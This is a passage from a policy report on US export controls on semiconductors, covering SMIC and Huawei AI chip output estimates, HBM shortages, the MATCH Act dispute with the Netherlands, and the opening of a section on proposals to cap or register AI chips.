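Toolmakers object that the rules cost them sales and therefore money for research. In their comments on the 2022 rule, many companies said that controls by the United States alone would encourage foreign manufacturers to "design out" American parts, so that their products would no longer fall under US rules. The United States would then lose both the business and its power to control it. In response to this concern, the Bureau of Industry and Security considers whether a buyer could replace an American product with a foreign one when it reviews licences.

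Lam Research, an American company that makes etching and deposition tools, says that US licence rules have already reduced its revenue from China and may reduce it further, according to EconoTimes' *Lam Says U.S. Export Rules Limit China Revenue* (2026). China still accounted for $2.89 billion, or 35 percent, of Lam's sales in the quarter that ended on 27 September 2026. Lam spent about 11 percent of its revenue on research in its 2025 financial year. If it lost all its Chinese sales and cut research in proportion, it would spend roughly $330 million less on research each quarter.

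That would be a serious loss, though less damaging now that the AI boom has raised sales elsewhere. Lam's sales outside China came to about $5.4 billion in the same quarter, slightly more than its sales in all countries a year earlier. If demand for memory and AI chips elsewhere fell again, Chinese customers would matter more. For now, the argument that American toolmakers cannot afford their research without Chinese sales is weaker than it was in 2022.

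The argument about Chinese competitors is stronger. Industry insiders quoted in Yicai Global's *China’s Chipmaking Equipment Industry Faces Shake-Out After Players Multiply, Insiders Say* (2026) said the restrictions had hastened the growth of China's toolmakers. Dozens of firms now develop or produce equipment for every major step of chipmaking. The head of an industry association says their products differ little, and the insiders expect many of the firms to merge. This suggests that much of the investment has gone into duplicate efforts. The surviving companies will probably be larger and more experienced, with a home market that American companies may find hard to win back even if the controls end.

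## SMIC and Huawei: making AI chips under the controls

SMIC was already making 7-nanometre chips when the United States issued its October 2022 rules. That July, TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart to study them, had found one in a Bitcoin-mining machine. SMIC had no EUV machines, so it printed the finest layers with repeated exposures on immersion DUV machines. A SemiAnalysis report, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), notes that ASML's NXT:1980 machines can do this work and that, in September 2025, ASML could still sell them to China, even to certain SMIC plants.

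In August 2023, Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro phone while the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, was visiting China. TechInsights found that SMIC had made the phone's main processor on an improved 7-nanometre process. Huawei had lost access to TSMC in 2020, and the phone showed that a Chinese foundry could now supply it with a complicated modern processor, but not what the chip cost or how many SMIC had to discard. Raimondo told Congress that she had no evidence of 7-nanometre production "at scale". Huawei's phones have since sold in the tens of millions, so SMIC can make phone chips at scale. AI processors are harder to make because their dies are several times larger.

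SMIC's newest process in mass production, N+3, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI. TrendForce (2025) reported that this is close to the density of TSMC's 6-nanometre process, but it is only half that of the 3-nanometre process Nvidia uses for its new Rubin chips. SMIC's next version should be about 20 percent denser. Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls at the White House and the State Department, told Congress in *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire, 2025) that China was two generations behind the leading chipmakers in 2019 and three in late 2025.

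Huawei is trying to get round this limit by stacking one layer of transistors on another, a method it calls LogicFolding. It uses the method in the Kirin 9050, the processor in its latest phone, according to Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*. Huawei says that folding increased the number of transistors per square millimetre by 54 percent. It does not plan to use LogicFolding in an AI chip until 2030, because large, hot dies are much harder to stack.

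Estimates of how many advanced wafers China makes differ widely. Patel and colleagues put SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025. The Wall Street Journal gave about 30,000 for all of China that year, according to 聯合新聞網's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增*, a Taiwanese news report. Nikkei's sources said fewer than 20,000 in February 2026, according to Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026). Some of these figures may describe capacity and others output. The Wall Street Journal and Nikkei both reported a target of roughly 500,000 wafers a month by 2030.

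SMIC may also get some help from Hua Hong, which can reportedly make 7-nanometre chips and is in line for some of Huawei's AI orders, according to FDD's *Commerce Department Seeks To Undercut Chinese AI Sector by Targeting Chipmakers* (2026). This helps explain why the Commerce Department sent toolmakers letters about Hua Hong in April 2026.

### How many AI chips Huawei makes

Huawei does not publish how many of its Ascend AI processors it makes, so outsiders estimate the number from memory supplies, shipments or unnamed sources. The newest estimates include a count by the research firm IDC and a Bloomberg report. Exame's *A Nvidia perde terreno na China. Até onde as chinesas podem avançar?* (2026) relays the IDC count, which Reuters obtained, and Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* carries the Bloomberg report.

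| Source | Period | Estimate | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | 2024 | 507,000 chips | SemiAnalysis's supply-chain data |
| Patel and colleagues | 2025 | 805,000 chips | The same |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million chips | Memory available for each type of chip |
| Wall Street Journal | 2026 | About 1.5 million chips | People with knowledge of Huawei's plans |
| Bloomberg | 2026 | Up to 1.6 million dies | People with knowledge of the plans; includes dies in stock |
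| IDC | First half of 2026 | 572,000 chips | Shipments to data centres in China |

Bloomberg's estimate for 2026 is probably the lowest, although its number is the largest, because it counts dies and each of Huawei's current AI processors contains two. Its 1.6 million dies would make about 800,000 processors. IDC's count fits the higher estimates only if Huawei ships more than 900,000 chips in the second half of the year. Epoch AI and the Wall Street Journal agree on the total, but their estimates are not fully independent, because Epoch AI takes half of its total from a press report of Huawei's plan to make 750,000 of one model.

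Epoch AI compares Huawei's output with Nvidia's by converting both to H100-equivalents, based on each chip's peak speed. The Ascend 950, Huawei's newest chip, counts as about half an H100. Epoch AI's total implies that the older Ascend 910C, which has larger dies, counts as about 0.8. The split in the last column is based on these two ratios.

| Chip, 2026 | Number | Source of memory | H100-equivalents |
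|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Probably Chinese, not HBM | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |
| Total | 1.5 million | | 880,000 |

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s. It expects Huawei to produce a quarter as many chips, with less than 4 percent as much total computing power. Using the ends of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges most favorable to Huawei raises that figure to only 6 percent.

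Peak speed is an imperfect measure. Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, so its chips probably spend more time idle than the comparison assumes. But much of the work of running a finished model depends on how fast the chip gets data from memory, and Huawei's chips compare better on that measure. If an Ascend 950DT costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, it may move as much data per dollar as Nvidia's B300.

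### From wafers to finished processors

A worked example shows why Huawei doesn't make more. Suppose SMIC sets aside 20,000 wafers a month for the Ascend 950, which has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each. Nobody outside the companies knows the yield. Epoch AI assumes, for illustration, that 70 percent of the dies for a Huawei phone processor work. For a die of that processor's size, 137 square millimetres, the simple yield formula gives a defect density of 0.26 per square centimetre. At that density, about 35 percent of the Ascend dies would work.

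1. A wafer has room for about 143 dies, so 20,000 wafers hold 2.86 million.
2. At a yield of 35 percent, about 1 million dies work.
3. Each processor needs two, which gives 500,000 sets.
4. If 80 percent survive packaging, the month's output is 400,000 processors.

That would come to 4.8 million processors a year, or 2.4 million H100-equivalents. The same wafers would yield only about 1.4 million of the older 910C, whose dies measure about 665 square millimetres. Epoch AI thinks this is why Huawei chose smaller dies for the 950, even though each chip does less work.

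Production is also slow. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend, compared with three months for similar processes at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Most wafers started after April therefore won't become finished processors until the following year.

Each finished processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The version of the 950DT that Huawei is probably making in 2026 holds four stacks, and Epoch AI estimates that Chinese factories can supply enough HBM for about 240,000 of these chips this year. That is one twentieth of the 4.8 million that SMIC could make in the example, and would take only about 1,000 of the 20,000 monthly wafers. Without more HBM, improving SMIC's yield would not increase the number of these chips that Huawei could finish.

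Huawei responded with the 950PR, which probably uses memory closer to the kind in phones. It receives data from memory less than half as fast as the 950DT. Huawei intends it for the stage in which a model reads a user's prompt, which requires a lot of arithmetic but moving less data to and from memory. The 950DT handles the stage in which the model writes its reply.

CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is expanding HBM production quickly from a very low base. SemiAnalysis estimates that it used 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 and will use 30,000 by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Huawei will have to share this supply with other Chinese chip designers. One of them, Cambricon, aims to make half a million AI chips in 2026 and also competes with Huawei for SMIC's wafers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500000 AI chips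 in 2026*.

Patel and colleagues predicted that the HBM shortage would reduce Huawei's output to between 250,000 and 300,000 chips in 2026. They were badly wrong about the total because they had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models, and because foreign HBM lasted longer than they expected. Their estimate for chips with Chinese HBM is close to Epoch AI's 240,000, although Epoch AI relied partly on SemiAnalysis's figures for CXMT.

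### Dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung

Huawei's figures for 2024 and 2025 are a poor guide to what China could make by itself, because some of its chips contained foreign-made parts. Patel and colleagues found that Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of the controls. According to Epoch AI, Huawei bought about $500 million of wafers through Sophgo, a Chinese company that has denied doing business with it. A teardown of the 910C found TSMC dies and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix. The Congressional Research Service reports that in May 2025 the US government concluded that Huawei had developed its Ascend chips in violation of American rules and warned that using the chips could also violate them.

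The 2.9 million TSMC dies were enough for every Ascend chip that Huawei shipped in those two years, even if a fifth of them failed in packaging. SMIC made some of the dies in those chips, so part of the TSMC stock probably lasted into 2026. Ascend output in those years therefore doesn't measure SMIC's progress.

Chinese companies also acquired about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them, including 7 million in the month between the December 2024 announcement of the HBM controls and the compliance deadline. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so the 13 million were enough for about 1.6 million chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share of the stacks in 2026.

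Smuggling is harder to measure. Epoch AI estimated it from unexplained revenue increases at two distributors of Samsung's products, and calls the result "highly speculative". If its figures are roughly right, chips with foreign HBM will account for about 43 percent of the compute Huawei produces in 2026. To replace them, Huawei would need Chinese HBM for another 760,000 Ascend 950DTs, more than three times what it has this year.

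### What the shortage did to Chinese AI

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI developer DeepSeek, told investors that Chinese AI chips were only two years behind American ones and that their hardware and software were good enough. But he said Chinese factories could not make enough of them, and he expected this shortage to remain the main constraint from 2026 to 2028 and to ease considerably in about five years. Because he has an interest in encouraging investors, his admission about supply is more persuasive than his claim about quality.

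Market reports suggest that Huawei's AI chips are in short supply. By August 2026 the Ascend 910C had sold out, and domestic chips could not fully replace Nvidia's H200, according to *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China, but Nvidia's H200 supply gap persists* (Liang, 2026), an article in DigiTimes. In September, Inc. Russia, a business news site, reported that Huawei had raised the price of the 950DT by 60 percent and blamed a shortage of components. Huawei has also said that it will not export many AI chips because it cannot meet demand at home.

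DeepSeek's experience casts some doubt on his claim about quality. The company tried to train a model called R2 on Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. It still wants to train on Chinese chips and expected the first suitable ones from Huawei in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. Large deliveries may slip into early 2027, according to Pravda.ru's *DeepSeek считает юани*, which is not a strong source.

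Meanwhile, Chinese developers have adapted by training their leading models mostly on Nvidia chips and using Chinese chips to answer users' questions. They process many requests together to get more use out of each chip, and they write software tailored to the hardware. DeepSeek has published tools for running calculations on the Ascend 950 and plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in Inner Mongolia. These would be equivalent to about 80,000 H100s and account for half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

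Huawei compensates for slow chips by connecting more of them. Nvidia's fastest network joins 72 processors in a rack, while Huawei's current system joins 384 and its next one up to 8,192. Such a system can hold a very large model, but it uses more power and has more parts that can fail. Chips at opposite ends also share connections that may become congested. Huawei has not published figures showing how well the largest system performs.

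China is much further behind in chips than in AI models. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had lagged the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. Chinese developers can stay this close because they still have Nvidia chips, rent others abroad and learn from published research. The lag in models is therefore a poor measure of how well the controls on chipmaking tools work, since those controls affect only the chips China makes itself. A compute shortage may also limit how many experiments a company can run or how many customers it can serve before it affects the company's best test score.

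Part of the shortage is now Beijing's choice. Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in early November 2026, pending the Chinese government's permission to enter the mainland in large numbers. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so these chips provide about two thirds as much compute as Huawei will produce all year. Chinese regulators have privately told companies to stop buying from Nvidia, according to the Wall Street Journal's sources, and a deputy prime minister reportedly called those who refuse Chinese chips traitors.

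Even so, IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia chips shipped to Chinese data centres in the first half of 2026, 44 percent fewer than a year earlier but still more than Huawei's 572,000. Huawei, however, claims to outsell Nvidia in China, and Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that the company's share there had "dropped to zero".

### Did the controls work?

McGuire and Epoch AI conclude that the controls have held China back by years. Without EUV machines, SMIC cannot match TSMC's transistor density, and without foreign HBM, Huawei cannot use all the dies SMIC could make. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1 percent of Nvidia's output, if it depends on Chinese HBM. By then CXMT should have relieved much of the memory shortage, and the low speed of each chip will matter more. The first Ascend to come close to Nvidia's 2024 B200 is due in late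 2028.

Some of these forecasts may be too pessimistic about Huawei. McGuire calculated from company plans that Huawei's best chip would be 4 percent as powerful as Nvidia's by the end of 2027. Huawei has since moved up the Ascend 960 by three quarters, to early 2027, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up*. Nvidia may also put less memory in its next flagship chip, Rubin Ultra, and the densest systems built from it have reportedly been delayed until 2028. If the 960 doubles the speed of the 950, as planned, it will be about 11 percent as fast as Nvidia's Rubin.

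Patel and colleagues also think the controls work, but they emphasize the leaks more. TSMC's dies and Samsung's memory supported Huawei's production for about two years. McGuire adds that China bought 90 of ASML's immersion machines in 2024, compared with 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022, and that foreign technicians still maintain equipment at SMIC's most advanced plants. If leaks matter this much, Huawei's output in 2027 and 2028 will depend largely on enforcement. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it could get from Chinese makers in 2028, its output would rise to about 11 million H100-equivalents. That much memory would cost more than $40 billion, and Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible.

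China's state press argues that the controls built up a rival industry. Global Times' *US chip curb debate cannot stymie China's AI progress* describes a cycle in which Chinese demand pays for Chinese research. SMIC's profit more than doubled in the third quarter of 2026, and its revenue reached a record $3.19 billion, though that is only about 7 percent of TSMC's. SMIC could gain still more customers from a newer American rule. The Economic Observer, a Chinese business newspaper, reported that after the United States tightened its checks on foreign foundries in November, TSMC suspended orders for chips at 16 nanometres and below from affected Chinese designers without a licence. If those designers turn to SMIC, their phone and car chips will compete with AI processors for its capacity.

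| Interpretation | What it predicts for 2027 and 2028 |
|---|---|
| The controls hold China back by years | Chinese chips stay at 5 to 7 nanometres; with only Chinese HBM, Huawei makes about 1 percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2028 |
| The controls leak | Huawei's output rises or falls with smuggling, stockpiles and foreign servicing |
| The controls built up a rival | China makes 100,000 advanced wafers a month by early 2028 and needs fewer American chips |

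The first interpretation fits the production figures best, and the leaks explain why the effect took so long to appear. Patel and colleagues estimated that with enough HBM for all its advanced dies, Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026. That would be about 4 million H100-equivalents, more than four times Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's actual output. The estimate probably overstates what the controls prevented, because those chips would need 40 million stacks of HBM in a year when buyers everywhere are short of it. But even a much smaller purchase would have raised Huawei's output considerably.

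Chinese chipmaking is growing, but the growth will probably matter more after 2028. SMIC's co-chief executive expects a severe capacity shortage in 2027 that lasts until the middle or second half of 2028, according to Global Times' *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*. SMIC still depends on foreign tools. McGuire told Congress that a fab with only Chinese equipment could probably make nothing finer than 90-nanometre chips. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, which assumes that CXMT and other memory makers expand very fast, Huawei produces 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents. That would be at least thirteen times its 2026 output but less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

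Huawei's output in 2027 should be easier to interpret, because the company will have used up most of the parts it stockpiled in 2024. If output keeps growing and teardowns find CXMT's memory in the new chips, Chinese industry will have advanced faster than Epoch AI expects. If teardowns instead find recent memory from Samsung or SK Hynix, the growth will have come from smuggling.

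## The MATCH Act and the dispute with the Netherlands

SMIC prints Huawei's AI processors on immersion DUV machines from the Dutch company ASML, whose engineers may still maintain them. A bill before the US Congress, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, would end sales of these machines to Chinese-owned fabs and restrict their maintenance. It would give the Dutch and other allied governments a few months to adopt the restrictions themselves. If they refused, the US Commerce Department would have to impose American rules on their companies. The Dutch government wants Congress to drop the bill. As of 4 December 2026 it was not law, but congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence act, which Congress has passed every year for half a century.

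### What the bill would ban

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), introduced on 2 April, would ban supplies of certain tools to anywhere in China and impose a broader ban on supplies to particular Chinese companies. The countrywide ban covers tools that China does not yet make in high volume and to the standard of the market leader. American officials would draw up the list, but it would have to include every immersion DUV machine, however old or imprecise. The Netherlands now requires licences for certain models and can grant them, but under the bill they would normally be refused.

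The list also has to include the tools that make the vertical connections in HBM, which Huawei's suppliers need most. Fabs that foreign companies already own in China are exempt, so Samsung and SK Hynix could keep equipping theirs.

The broader ban covers SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT and YMTC by name. It also applies to Chinese toolmakers, other Chinese-owned fabs that make advanced chips, and companies that have joint research agreements with any of these. A supplier would need a licence to send them anything within US jurisdiction, including spare parts, or to service equipment they already have. Officials would normally refuse. The bill extends US jurisdiction to any foreign product that has any amount of controlled American content or contains a chip made with American technology.

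Supporters hope to close a gap in the existing rules, which let a chipmaker equip an older plant while it runs an advanced one nearby. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* describes the change as a move from controls on individual plants to controls that also depend on the company and its affiliates.

### The deadline for allies

| Time after the bill becomes law | What American officials must do |
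|---|---|
| At once | Begin talks with countries that make the listed tools |
| 60 days | Send Congress a list of tools and Chinese facilities |
| 90 days | Tell Congress how the talks are going |
| 150 days | Issue the American rules and report whether each ally has matched them |
| Up to 240 days | Finish the same work, if they have used a single 90-day extension |

The extension is available only if an ally is taking concrete steps towards its own controls. If the president signs the defence act just before Christmas 2026, the deadline will fall in late May 2027, or late August with the extension. By then, Chinese chipmakers would have had more than a year's notice from the bill's introduction. Lawmakers acknowledged in both versions of the bill that chipmakers might use a delay to stockpile machines.

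If an ally does not act in time, the Commerce Department would have to claim jurisdiction over the listed tools that the ally's companies export, restrict the use of American components in them, or do both. It would also have to control servicing by those companies. In 2019 American officials could not block the sale of an EUV machine because too little of its value was American. The bill would remove that obstacle by lowering the threshold for American content to zero. The power to restrict components may matter even more, because ASML makes light sources in San Diego.

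The United States could lift its controls for an ally that adopted equivalent ones. If the ally later weakened its controls, the United States would have to restore its own within 60 days.

A company that ignored the rules could be fined, have its assets seized and lose access to American technology, according to *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. But cutting ASML off completely would seriously harm the United States, because Intel, Micron and TSMC's Arizona fabs all need its machines. The threat is therefore credible mainly because ASML would probably comply before the United States carried it out. ASML would rather lose its Chinese sales than its American suppliers and customers.

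### How the text changed

The U.S. Senate's version of the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* is dated 13 April 2026. ChinaTalk considers it identical in substance to the House bill and different mainly in tone, because the Senate text calls for "positive incentives" to win allies over. Several other differences between the bills could matter in practice.

| | House bill as introduced | Senate bill as introduced |
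|---|---|---|
| Companies named in the opening statement | Fifteen, including ten equipment companies | Five |
| Facilities linked to listed companies | Includes any they have ever owned, or that manufacture at their direction | Those they own or operate, or that are under common ownership or control |
| Condition for imposing US rules on an ally | The ally has not adopted the controls | The same, and talks have failed and further delay would materially harm US security |
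| When a Chinese tool counts as a substitute | It matches the leader's product and is made in high volume | Chinese production meets 75 percent of demand, and advanced chipmakers elsewhere would be equally willing to use it |
| Expiry | After five years | None |

The shorter list of names changes little, because the binding provisions in both versions cover all Chinese toolmakers. The Senate version's security condition gives officials more room to avoid a confrontation. The Senate version also defines a substitute more precisely and fairly strictly, so most Chinese lithography machines would not qualify as substitutes for years.

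The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April, but it advanced little further until November. On 12 November three House committee chairmen called on Congress to include it in the defence act, according to the Epoch Times report *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026). By then, a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had made lawmakers more concerned about the company's compliance with export rules and increased support for stricter laws.

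Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on 3 December, Eastland reported for Bloomberg. Leaders had agreed to one concession, under which companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted tools instead of facing an outright ban. Congress had not published the final text, so it was unclear which customers could expect a licence. Both houses still had to vote, probably in mid-December, and the administration could still lobby for changes. In 2025 Nvidia had got a different chip bill removed from the defence act at a similar stage.

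ChinaTalk emphasises that an act of Congress would prevent future presidents from relaxing the controls on their own. The administration could not easily bargain over these rules the way it did over chip-design software in 2025. The concession on servicing restores some of the administration's freedom to bargain, since officials could grant or refuse licences as relations with China changed.

### Why servicing matters

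A ban on new machines limits how fast a fab can grow, while a servicing ban reduces what it can produce with the machines it already has. Lasers wear out, gases run low, optics drift and software needs updating. The bill's definition of servicing covers all this upkeep, whether done in person or remotely, as well as training and advice on adjusting a process. ASML and Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest toolmaker, keep full-time staff at Chinese fabs to do this work. American toolmakers have had to stop doing it at advanced Chinese fabs.

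China's fabs had acquired at least 340 DUV machines by late 2026, more than twice as many as three years earlier, according to an estimate in Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. If poor maintenance reduced the time these machines were working from 90 percent to 70 percent, they would process 22 percent fewer wafers, equivalent to losing about 75 machines. The loss would be especially serious for advanced chips. Industry insiders put the yield from repeated exposures at about 40 percent, compared with the usual 80, so a Chinese fab already has to process twice as many wafers for each working chip.

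Predictions vary on how quickly production would suffer. Some experts cited by ChinaTalk think all the affected tools would be inoperable within a year. IO+, a Dutch technology news site, expects yields to deteriorate within 12 to 18 months (*Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, says Huawei's existing machines could become obsolete in a few years.

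ChinaTalk doubts that the fabs would stop. Most of the engineers who maintain ASML's and Tokyo Electron's tools in China are Chinese, and local companies could hire them at higher salaries. Replacement parts would be harder to find. An immersion machine's laser usually comes from Cymer, which ASML owns, or from Gigaphoton in Japan, though RSLaser in Beijing might supply one. Unauthorised dealers already sell copied parts for many tools. Hindustan Times quotes a lithography veteran who expects a Chinese competitor to hire ASML's local staff, take its machines apart and study their data.

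Experience with American tools since 2022 supports some of this scepticism. SMIC lost the American companies' engineers and still expanded its advanced production. But it could turn to Japanese and Chinese suppliers for etching and deposition tools, whereas nobody in China makes a lithography machine equal to ASML's. A servicing ban would probably reduce output gradually as stocks of parts ran down, and would do much more damage if Japan joined.

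### The sponsors' case and ASML's revenue

The bill's sponsors include senior members of both parties, among them Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer. They want to stop the United States and its partners from selling China equipment it cannot build itself, according to Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer And Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*. They also think it unfair that American companies have given up business in China that their Dutch and Japanese competitors have kept. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026), "Without these tools, China can't make their own chips." He was exaggerating, since China already has hundreds of the machines, but a ban would make it much harder for China to expand advanced production.

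ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that the bill would make China develop its own machines faster. The company also has a lot of revenue to lose. Zhang reports that China accounted for 29.1 percent of ASML's total net sales in 2025, including servicing. IO+ puts China's share of all revenue at 33 percent, but that is probably its share of machine sales alone. The lower percentage implies about €9.5 billion, close to the roughly €9 billion that ASML expects from China in 2026. China's share will still fall to about a fifth, mainly because other customers are buying much more.

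Only part of that revenue is at risk. David Dai of Bernstein Research estimates that a complete ban on immersion exports to China would affect 16 percent of ASML's current revenue, or about €7 billion a year, according to *ASML Aktie im Zangengriff der Politik*, a German stock-market report. JPMorgan expects the bill to reduce ASML's 2028 revenue by about 10 percent.

IO+ reports that Dassen warned a full servicing ban would cut ASML's revenue by 14 to 15 percent. That seems too high for servicing alone, so the figure probably includes lost machine sales. *ASML Aktie* (2026), another German stock-market report, published on 4 December, says service and upgrades made up about 28 percent of ASML's worldwide revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If a fifth of that came from China, it would be less than 6 percent of total revenue. ASML could absorb a 14 to 15 percent loss in the present boom,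 but Chinese sales also help pay for the research that keeps it ahead.

### The memory shortage

CXMT and YMTC make memory for phones and computers as well as for AI. Hindustan Times objects that the bill would restrict the supply of memory when the industry is counting on new Chinese production to bring down soaring prices. China also makes about two thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and household electronics, and could not expand that production without more DUV machines.

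How soon the MATCH Act affected memory buyers would depend mostly on whether ASML could keep servicing its machines at Chinese memory makers. CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough ASML machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+, so ending sales would have little effect on their output before about 2029. Ending maintenance could reduce their output much earlier. If it did, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron would have more reason to use their production lines for ordinary memory instead of HBM, and AI developers outside China might pay more for chips.

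Exempting CXMT altogether would defeat much of the bill's purpose, since Huawei depends on the company for HBM. A licensing system could in principle allow maintenance for ordinary memory and refuse it for HBM, but both products begin with the same kind of DRAM wafer, so officials would have to check what the fab did with its output. Banning only the tools that make HBM's vertical connections would be easier to enforce and would leave more ordinary memory on the market.

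### China's possible retaliation

Chinese commentators present the bill as American coercion at the expense of allies. In Global Times' *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies’ expense*, Xin Qiang of Fudan University says such measures undermine allies' trust in the United States. After Dutch foreign minister Tom Berendsen visited Beijing in November 2026, the Chinese and Dutch governments issued a declaration reaffirming their consultations on export controls.

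Critical minerals give China stronger leverage, because it dominates the refining of several metals that electronics makers need. In July 2023, days after the Dutch government published its rule on immersion machines, China announced that it would require licences to export gallium and germanium, which manufacturers use in some chips and optical equipment. In 2025 it began to require export licences for several rare earths and for the magnets made from them, which ASML also uses in its machines. Shortages soon worried carmakers in Europe and the United States.

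The Dutch have also experienced retaliation. In autumn 2025 their government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and within weeks European carmakers warned that they might have to stop production for lack of very simple chips. The Dutch government suspended its order in November.

*ASML Aktie* (2026), an article of 3 December on the same German site, reports that trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma had so far seen no sign that China planned to retaliate over the MATCH Act. He said Beijing regarded the bill as an American matter. This may give the Dutch government a reason to keep opposing the bill even if it expects to lose. China would have less reason to punish the Netherlands for controls that the United States imposed over Dutch objections than for controls the Netherlands adopted itself.

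### Who decides about Dutch machines

Dutch ministers had gone to Washington twice by June 2026 to discuss the bill, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). Their public statements became stronger as the vote approached. In November the foreign ministry called the bill's reach "unacceptable between partners", according to a Politico report relayed in Freedom Bunker's *America's China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026). Quell's *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (2026) reports that Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all. Prime minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" and said he would write to Congress.

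The Dutch government accepts export controls in principle. It has refused to let ASML sell EUV machines to China and requires licences for many immersion machines, but it wants to decide each case itself and coordinate with allies voluntarily. It also sees a double standard in American sales of AI chips to China. That complaint may soon weaken somewhat, because the defence act is also due to ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Nvidia still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October.

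Other European governments have taken the Dutch side. Germany, whose companies Zeiss and TRUMPF supply ASML and could be affected, has objected, according to UA.News' *Premier Holandii krytykuje amerykański MATCH Act*. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed" and insisted that there was "no leakage" from European controls. SMIC makes AI processors with ASML machines that those controls allowed it to buy, so the American complaint is about what the rules permit. Šefčovič may be right that exporters obey them.

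France has said that all the EU's trade instruments remain available. One of them, the blocking statute, can forbid European companies from complying with particular foreign laws. If the EU used it here, ASML might have to break either American or European law. ASML would still need parts from San Diego, so European law could protect its right to sell machines more easily than its ability to build them.

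On 4 December Sjoerdsma rejected the concession on servicing. His government still wanted to stop the bill and would consider how to resist it if it passed, according to Trading Center's *ASML, l’Olanda respinge il compromesso USA sul MATCH Act*, an Italian financial news report. The concession would let ASML continue some maintenance, but the United States would decide which customers could receive it. The Dutch could avoid American control by adopting equivalent restrictions under their own law, but they would have to replace case-by-case decisions with a general policy of refusal. By early December their ministers had said nothing to suggest that they would.

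## Proposals to cap or monitor chip production worldwide

A production control would apply to Chinese fabs as well as TSMC, Samsung and Intel, whereas the MATCH Act would hold back Chinese fabs while the other three kept expanding. No government has tried such a control for AI chips, so the evidence comes from written proposals, rough calculations and experience with weapons treaties.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international agreements on AI. Seven would keep a register of where AI chips are, six would track chips as factories produce them, three would send inspectors into the factories, and only two would cap the number of chips. Four of the eight are studies of verification methods that leave open what the limits should be, but even among the four complete plans, only two include a cap.

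### The main designs

Sastry and colleagues describe one version of a chip register, in which chipmakers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer of an advanced AI chip to a shared ledger that auditors could check. Each chip would carry a physical identifier, but nobody has settled how to add one cheaply without damaging the chip.

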